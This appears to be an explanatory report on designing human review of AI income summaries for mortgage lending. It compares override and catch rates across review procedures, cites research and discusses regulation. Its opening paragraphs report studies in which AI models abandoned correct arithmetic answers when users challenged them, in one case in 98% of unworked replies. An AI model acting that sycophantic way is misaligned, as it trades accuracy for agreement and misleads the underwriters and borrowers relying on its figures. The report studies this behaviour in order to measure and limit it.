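None of these researchers tested such replies on underwriters, but some models recalculate when a user challenges them. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) challenged models on arithmetic questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed working in 15% of its replies without a challenge and in 70% to 91% under four of the six polite challenges. Most of the replies with working ended with the right answer. When a user expressed a fairly confident opposing opinion, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its answer in 98% of the replies that showed no working, and it was more likely to abandon right answers than wrong ones.

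Having its working already in the conversation can make an AI more likely to keep its answer when challenged, whether that answer is right or wrong. When Huang and Zhang gave Sonnet 4.6 a correct derivation as its earlier answer, challenges raised the rate at which it changed its mind by 4 to 6 percentage points, compared with 17 to 32 points when the earlier answer gave only the value and the conclusion. But a derivation with a mistake also made the model more likely to keep the wrong answer under some challenges, and the benefit of a correct derivation was uncertain on new questions. After an objection, the AI should therefore read the pay slip again instead of repeating its earlier sum.

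A lender cannot tell from a model's accuracy how the model will respond to objections. *Who Flips?* (2026) found that seven leading models differed greatly in how often they abandoned right answers, even when their accuracy was similar. *Feedback Indices to Evaluate LLM Responses to Rebuttals* (Dunlap, Parent and Widenhorn, 2026) proposes separate scores for accepting wrong objections and following right ones. A lender could calculate both scores by raising the same objection on two sets of seeded files, one where the objection is wrong and one where it is right, and could repeat the test whenever the model changes.

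## Choosing a review procedure that limits both errors

A lender can change its review procedure and keep the same underwriters and AI. It can show the AI's figure later, send fewer files to review, or have a second person check overrides before they take effect. Any of these changes can affect both the wrong-override rate, u, and the catch rate, c, so a change that reduces one kind of error may increase the other.

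### Showing the AI's answer later

Researchers originally delayed AI advice to reduce over-reliance. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested "cognitive forcing functions", steps that make people think about a case before they can adopt the AI's answer. In a nutrition task, participants had to wait for the advice, ask for it, or give their own answer first. These steps reduced over-reliance compared with showing the advice and an explanation immediately, but participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. The paper pools its results across the three steps, so it is hard to tell how well each one worked.

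In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) tested different kinds of delay separately and counted both errors. Participants decided whether two photographs showed the same man, with help from an AI that was right 92.5% of the time.

In the first experiment, 80 people saw the AI's answer immediately for half of the pairs and had to press a key to see it for the other half. They pressed it only 26.5% of the time. Having to ask made them slightly less accurate on pairs the AI got right, because they often didn't see a correct answer that would have helped. This is not strictly an override, but it results in the same error. On pairs the AI got wrong, they did somewhat better, though the difference was not statistically significant.

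In a second experiment, 77 people always saw the AI's answer and could ask for a score of how similar the faces were. They asked 12.6% of the time, and after asking they were less likely to follow the AI, even when it was right. Kokje and colleagues think people asked when they already doubted the answer. A lender that puts the AI's workings behind a button should expect more overrides among underwriters who open them, whether or not the workings caused the doubt.

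In the third experiment, 86 people gave their own answer first for some of the pairs. They saw the AI's answer only if it disagreed with theirs, and could then change their own. The table compares this procedure with showing the AI's answer from the start. The last three rows are derived from the published figures.

| | AI's answer shown at once | Own answer first |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong overrides, as a share of all decisions | 5.58% | 4.01% |
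| AI errors left standing, as a share of all decisions | 2.12% | 2.82% |
| Wrong-override rate, u | 6.0% | 4.3% |
| Catch rate, c | 72% | 62% |
| Final accuracy | 92.3% | 93.2% |

Kokje and colleagues conclude that delaying advice can reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance. In the final decisions in this experiment, however, people who answered first made fewer wrong overrides but left more of the AI's errors in place. The procedure could not catch most of those errors because the person had made the same mistake as the AI, so no disagreement appeared and nobody looked again. These shared mistakes occurred in 1.92% of all decisions.

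The paper's conclusion is based on what people did after they saw that the AI disagreed with them. When the AI was right, they kept their own answer in 40.8% of these cases. Only 10.6% of the AI's correct answers led to a disagreement, so people overrode 4.3% of all its correct answers, as the table shows. Under-reliance looks severe in the 40.8% figure because that figure excludes the easy pairs, on which nearly everyone would have accepted the AI's answer.

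The difference in final accuracy between the two procedures was not statistically significant, and the participants were not professionals. They could also consult only two photographs, whereas an underwriter can go back to the pay slip. Calculating every income before seeing the summary would also use up most of the time the AI was supposed to save.

### Reviewing only the low-confidence files

Under selective automation, the lender accepts the AI's answer without review when the AI's confidence is above a threshold, and sends the remaining cases to people. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025, revised August 2026) offers a way to choose that threshold from data. Two of the three authors also worked on the radiology experiment described earlier.

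Their main example is fact-checking. The AI gives each statement a calibrated probability, x, of being true. An AI working alone picks the likelier answer, so it is right with probability max(x, 1 − x). The researchers then measure V(x), the share of statements that people classify correctly when they see x. People should decide where:

V(x) > max(x, 1 − x)

The AI should decide the remaining cases. If people combined the AI's probability with their own evidence perfectly, V(x) would never fall below the AI's accuracy, because they could always follow the AI when they had nothing better. Automation therefore helps only where people combine the two imperfectly.

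Once researchers know V(x) from one set of decisions, they can predict the accuracy of procedures they have not tried, such as hiding the AI's probability or showing it only as a traffic-light color. The prediction assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see. That assumption can fail if the wording matters, or if people and the AI tend to struggle with the same cases.

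To estimate V(x), the researchers asked 1,501 people in the US in July 2024 to judge 30 statements each. The statements came from a database built on Wikipedia, and each was shown with a probability from GPT-4o. Participants could search the web, which GPT-4o could not, and earned 35 cents for each correct answer plus a chance to win $20.

People were right 73.5% of the time, almost the same as GPT-4o's 73.3%, but which was more accurate depended on GPT-4o's confidence. When GPT-4o put the probability that a statement was true at 50%, people were right 62% of the time. When it put the probability below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better by following it. They also spent about 40% less time on a statement when GPT-4o was certain it was true than when it put the probability at 50%.

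In September 2024, 2,000 new participants tried five procedures. In the table, average time includes the statements that no person looked at.

| Procedure | Accuracy | Average time per statement |
|---|---|---|
| People decide everything, without the AI's probability | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
| People decide everything, with the probability | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| People decide everything, with one of three signals | 72.5% | 45 seconds |
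| AI decides the confident cases, people decide the rest without its probability | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
| AI decides the confident cases, people decide the rest with its probability | 74.9% | 20 seconds |
| AI decides everything | 73.3% | None |

Selective automation was the most accurate approach and more than halved the time people spent. Having people decide everything with the AI's help was slightly less accurate than letting the AI decide alone. Seeing the AI's probability helped people a lot when they judged every statement, but when they judged only the statements the AI was uncertain about, it added just 0.2 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. In that uncertain range, the difference between a probability of 45% and one of 60% gives people little useful information.

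Agarwal and colleagues also estimated how accurate decisions would be if software combined each participant's stated probability with the AI's in the best possible way. Accuracy would have reached 75.3%, compared with 74.9% for selective automation, so collecting people's own answers and merging them with the AI's would have added complexity for very little gain.

### Why automation helped

Participants made poor use of confident AI answers mainly because they were overconfident in their own. In the first stage, 29% of the statements they called definitely false were true, and 16% of those they called definitely true were false. The researchers estimated that correcting this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, compared with 0.1 points for correcting the tendency to give the AI too little weight.

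The radiologists had the opposite problem. In the formula from the radiology experiment, where 1 is the correct weight, they gave the AI's evidence a weight of 0.26 and their own about 0.9. The fact-checkers gave the AI's evidence 0.8 and their own 1.6. The underwriter thought there was a 25% chance that a salary was paid every two weeks before reading an AI report that should have raised it to 75%. With the fact-checkers' weights, the underwriter would estimate 50%, because giving too much weight to the bank statement would cancel out the report.

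Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals may understand their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves and are more open to it. This is a guess, because there was only one experiment on each group and the tasks were very different. The distinction matters to a lender because proof that the AI is accurate would do little to change the decisions of underwriters who already believe it is accurate but trust their own reading more. Selective automation avoids both distrust and overconfidence on the files it covers, since no reviewer can override the AI's decisions.

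The researchers also predicted results for a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which classified 86.4% of the statements correctly when it could search the web. If people responded to its probabilities as they had to GPT-4o's, the best procedure would send people 13.9% of the statements and reach 86.7% accuracy. Having people decide every statement with the model's help would lower accuracy to 83.0%. No participants worked with the newer model, so these figures depend on that assumption. Problems with the answer key also make the figures less reliable. When the researchers checked 20 of the model's apparent errors by hand, 12 came from a wrong or ambiguous key.

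### When confidence doesn't find the right files

Selective automation needs an AI that can flag its likely errors and people who do better than the AI on the files it passes to them. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, by Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, found that people usually didn't do better on those cases. The researchers gave GPT-5-mini and more than 420 online participants questions from nine sources, ranging from graduate-level science to spotting deception. On the 952 questions in the main test, the AI was right 68.9% of the time and a majority vote of participants was right 49.9% of the time. Choosing between the two by confidence gave the right answer 69.3% of the time.

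That gain of 0.4 points could easily be chance, since the study had only about a 5% probability of detecting an effect so small. The researchers give two reasons why the gain was not larger. First, people were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of questions, so even perfect selection could not have added more than 8.9 points. Second, the AI's confidence was much the same whether it was right or wrong, so it was a poor way to find those questions, and no better than chance on the deception questions.

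The two experiments differ in what people could add. The fact-checkers beat GPT-4o by 12 points on statements where its probability was 50%, probably in part because they could search the web. In the test by Xu and colleagues, the 122 low-confidence questions were hard for both the AI, which got 37.7% right, and people working alone, who got 28.4% right. An earlier study by Jain and colleagues (2025), which covered only fact-checking, found that people and AI could do better together, which also suggests that the task matters.

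People's accuracy on the low-confidence questions rose to 38.3% when they saw the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the AI's own answer was right, compared with a statistically insignificant 5.3 points where it was wrong. The assistance therefore helped people accept correct answers more than it helped them find mistakes. That would be useful against under-reliance, but it is of little use to a lender that sends files to underwriters mainly to catch AI errors.

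Underwriters can add information to many doubtful files, for example by asking for a clearer copy of a pay slip or phoning the employer. But if the AI's confidence is low because the rules on a type of income are difficult, the underwriter may find them difficult too, and the file should go to a specialist.

### Setting the threshold for income summaries

A lender can apply the method by grouping audited or seeded files by the AI's confidence. For each group, it compares the AI's accuracy with the accuracy of the final figures after review. Take the earlier example of a calibrated AI that marks 800 of 1,000 summaries at 99% and the other 200 at 79%. If underwriters override 10% of correct summaries and fix 60% of wrong ones in both groups, review changes accuracy as follows:

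- confident files: from 99% to 89.7%
- other files: from 79% to 83.7%

Rearranging the break-even from earlier gives the threshold directly. Review raises accuracy only on groups of files where the AI's accuracy is below:

c / (c + u)

With c at 60% and u at 10%, the threshold is 0.6/0.7, or 85.7%. If an accepted AI error is k times as bad as a wrong override, the threshold becomes kc / (kc + u). When k is 5, it rises to 96.8%, so the lender should review more files, but still not the confident group.

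These figures depend on the confidence levels staying accurate. A new pay-slip format or a model update could change them, and the lender would not notice without checking accepted files, so it should keep auditing a random sample. In 300 auto-accepted files, auditors would expect to find about three errors if the error rate were 1% and nine if it were 3%. Confidence that a document was read correctly is also not evidence that the document is genuine, so the lender must still confirm employment on files that skip the income review.

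### A second check on overrides

Wrong overrides can occur only where an underwriter changes a figure, so a second person can look for them without reviewing every file. For every 1,000 summaries in the running example, the second person would check 125 overrides, of which 95 are wrong and 30 are catches.

The second checker should see the borrower's documents and both figures with their workings, but not which figure came from the AI. Otherwise the checker may judge the software instead of the figures. The order of the figures should be random, because participants in the study by Xu and colleagues tended to fix on the first of two suggestions even when the second was right. In the first mortgage file, the checker would see $5,200 and $4,800, learn that they differ only in pay frequency, and turn to the pay slip. Thirteen payments by 26 June would show that the borrower is paid every two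 weeks and that $5,200 is correct.

None of these experiments tested a second checker. The closest evidence is the third face-matching experiment, in which people had to reconsider their own answer whenever the AI disagreed. They gave up 59% of their wrong answers and 16% of their right ones. If a second look at overrides changed decisions at the same rates in the mortgage example, it would reverse 56 wrong overrides and about five correct ones. But those participants first decided without seeing the AI's answer. An underwriter who has already rejected the AI's figure may be harder to persuade, which is a reason to have someone else take the second look.

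The check cannot find AI errors that underwriters accepted, because those files never reach the second person. It may also discourage good overrides, since underwriters can avoid an argument by leaving the AI's figure alone. A lender could detect this by seeding summaries with known errors and tracking whether underwriters catch fewer of them. It should also avoid counting reversed overrides against individual underwriters.

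### Comparing the procedures on 1,000 summaries

The table applies each procedure to the same invented set of 1,000 summaries, of which 950 are correct. Current review has a u of 10% and a c of 60%. The last column counts each AI error left in a file as five errors.

| Procedure | Wrong overrides | AI errors left | Total errors | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current review | 95 | 20 | 115 | 195 |
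| Accept every summary | 0 | 50 | 50 | 250 |
| Own answer first, if u rises to 14% and c to 80% | 133 | 10 | 143 | 183 |
| Own answer first, if u and c change as in face matching | 68 | 24 | 92 | 188 |
| Auto-accept 800 confident files, review 200 | 16 | 25 | 41 | 140 |
| Second check on all overrides | 19 | 23 | 42 | 134 |
| Auto-accept 800, with a second check on the rest | 3 | 27 | 30 | 140 |

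The first version of "own answer first" assumes that underwriters who have worked out a figure defend it more firmly, whether it is right or wrong. The second version reduces u and c by the same proportions as in the experiment by Kokje and colleagues. The 800 confident files contain 8 errors. The second check reverses 80% of wrong overrides and 10% of right ones.

The ranking depends heavily on how much weight an accepted error gets. Accepting every summary produces less than half as many errors as current review, but it is the worst choice once accepted errors count five times. Having underwriters answer first and defend their figures produces the most errors, but it beats current review on the weighted total.

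Selective automation and the second check both limit both kinds of error. Auto-accepting the 800 confident files lets through about 5 errors that underwriters would have caught, but prevents 79 wrong overrides. The second check keeps nearly all the catches and removes most of the wrong overrides. Combining them gives the fewest errors but no better weighted total than auto-acceptance alone, because auto-acceptance leaves so few wrong overrides that reversing them only just makes up for the catches lost in the second check.

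The choice between the two can depend on labour costs. At the earlier costs of $500 for a wrong override and $2,500 for an accepted error, the second check reduces the cost of errors by about $2,900 more than auto-acceptance does. But with the second check, underwriters still have to review the 800 confident files. If that takes more than about 3.6 minutes per file, at $1 a minute, auto-acceptance is cheaper overall, even before counting the cost of the second checks.

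Both procedures are sensitive to the quality of the judgement behind them:

- If the AI's confidence were useless, the 800 auto-accepted files would contain 40 errors instead of 8. Total errors would be 63, which still looks like an improvement on 115, but the weighted total would rise to 239.
- If second checkers reversed half of all overrides at random, total errors would fall to about 83 and the weighted total would rise to about 223.

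In both cases, the total number of errors falls because fewer overrides stand, though no one has become better at telling right figures from wrong ones. A lender that counts only total errors could adopt either version and think it had improved its review.

Underwriters may also behave differently when they see only doubtful files. They might take more care, or come to expect errors and override more freely. If u doubled to 20% on the 200 reviewed files, auto-acceptance would produce about 56 errors, still half as many as current review. The lender can measure any change in behavior by randomly assigning files to the old and new procedures for a few months, with seeded summaries in both.

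### What the rules require

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk AI systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, remain aware of automation bias, and disregard or override the output. The article does not mention the opposite failure, rejecting correct output, or specify how often people should override.

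A tool that only summarises income might fall outside these duties, because the Act exempts some systems that do narrow or preparatory tasks, unless they profile people. The high-risk duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them for uses such as credit scoring, to 2 December 2027 at the latest. A lender with European customers should confirm which date now applies.

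In the United States, Fannie Mae's letter on AI governance took effect on 6 August 2026, according to Cooley's *Fannie Mae Issues AI/ML Governance Framework for Sellers and Servicers*. It also covers AI that vendors and subcontractors use, according to National Mortgage Professional's *Fannie Mae AI Governance Deadline Arrives Aug. 6* (2026). The April text requires lenders to manage AI risks according to their own risk tolerance but prescribes no review procedure, so a lender that auto-accepts some summaries should be ready to show the evidence for its threshold. Fannie Mae updated the letter on 21 October 2026. Its list of policy changes gives the date but doesn't describe the revision, so lenders should check their procedures against the new text.

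Freddie Mac added AI requirements to its own guide in December 2025, and they took effect on 3 March 2026. ABA Banking Journal's *Freddie Mac issues guidelines for AI use by mortgage companies* (2025) describes them as covering transparency, accountability and ethical use. A lender that sells to both companies now has two sets of rules to meet. Both sets build on a 2022 bulletin from the companies' regulator, the Federal Housing Finance Agency. According to National Mortgage Professional's *AI Governance in Mortgage Banking*, the bulletin's topics include monitoring, explainability and changes in a model's performance over time.

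Banks have tracked overrides for longer, because they have used credit scores for decades. A "low-side" override approves an applicant who scored below the cut-off, and a "high-side" override refuses one who scored above it. Under-reliance would appear in the high-side overrides. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency told banks to examine the reasons for overrides and track how the overrides performed. Under this guidance, a model might need revision if its override rate was high or if overrides consistently improved on its results.

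That advice is sensible for low-side overrides, where the bank makes the loan and sees what happens. In a high-side override the bank declines the loan, so it never learns whether the applicant would have repaid, which is known as the selective-labels problem. US regulators issued new model-risk guidance in April 2026, so the 2011 text is no longer current.

### Why a target override rate misleads

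Setting a target for overrides doesn't reliably improve review, because underwriters can meet it without getting better at choosing which summaries to override. This applies whether managers at a lender that tracks overrides want a maximum to guard against under-reliance or a minimum to guard against blind acceptance.

In the running example, underwriters override 12.5% of summaries. Suppose managers set a maximum of 5%, the AI's error rate, and underwriters comply by cutting wrong overrides and catches in the same proportion. They would make 38 wrong overrides and 12 catches. Total errors would fall from 115 to 76, but the weighted total would rise from 195 to 228 because 38 of the AI's 50 errors would remain. The result would be worse if underwriters dropped the overrides that took the most effort to justify and those were the catches.

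A minimum override rate does harm more directly. A lender that wants to show a regulator that its human oversight is real might require underwriters to override at least 15% of summaries. They would need another 25 overrides from the 875 summaries they now accept, of which 855 are correct. If they chose the 25 at random, about 24 of the overrides would replace a correct figure with a wrong one.

A target override rate also goes out of date when the AI changes. If the lender upgrades to an AI that is 99% accurate but keeps the 5% target, underwriters must override 50 of every 1,000 summaries when only 10 contain errors. Even if they caught all 10, the other 40 overrides would be of correct summaries.

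The override rate is still worth watching for sudden changes. A jump could mean that the AI has started misreading a payroll company's new pay slips, or that one bad error has made underwriters wary of all its output. Either could cause the same increase, so the lender should audit a sample of the new overrides before telling anyone to make fewer of them. To judge the procedure itself, managers need u and c, measured on the same files and reported with margins of error.
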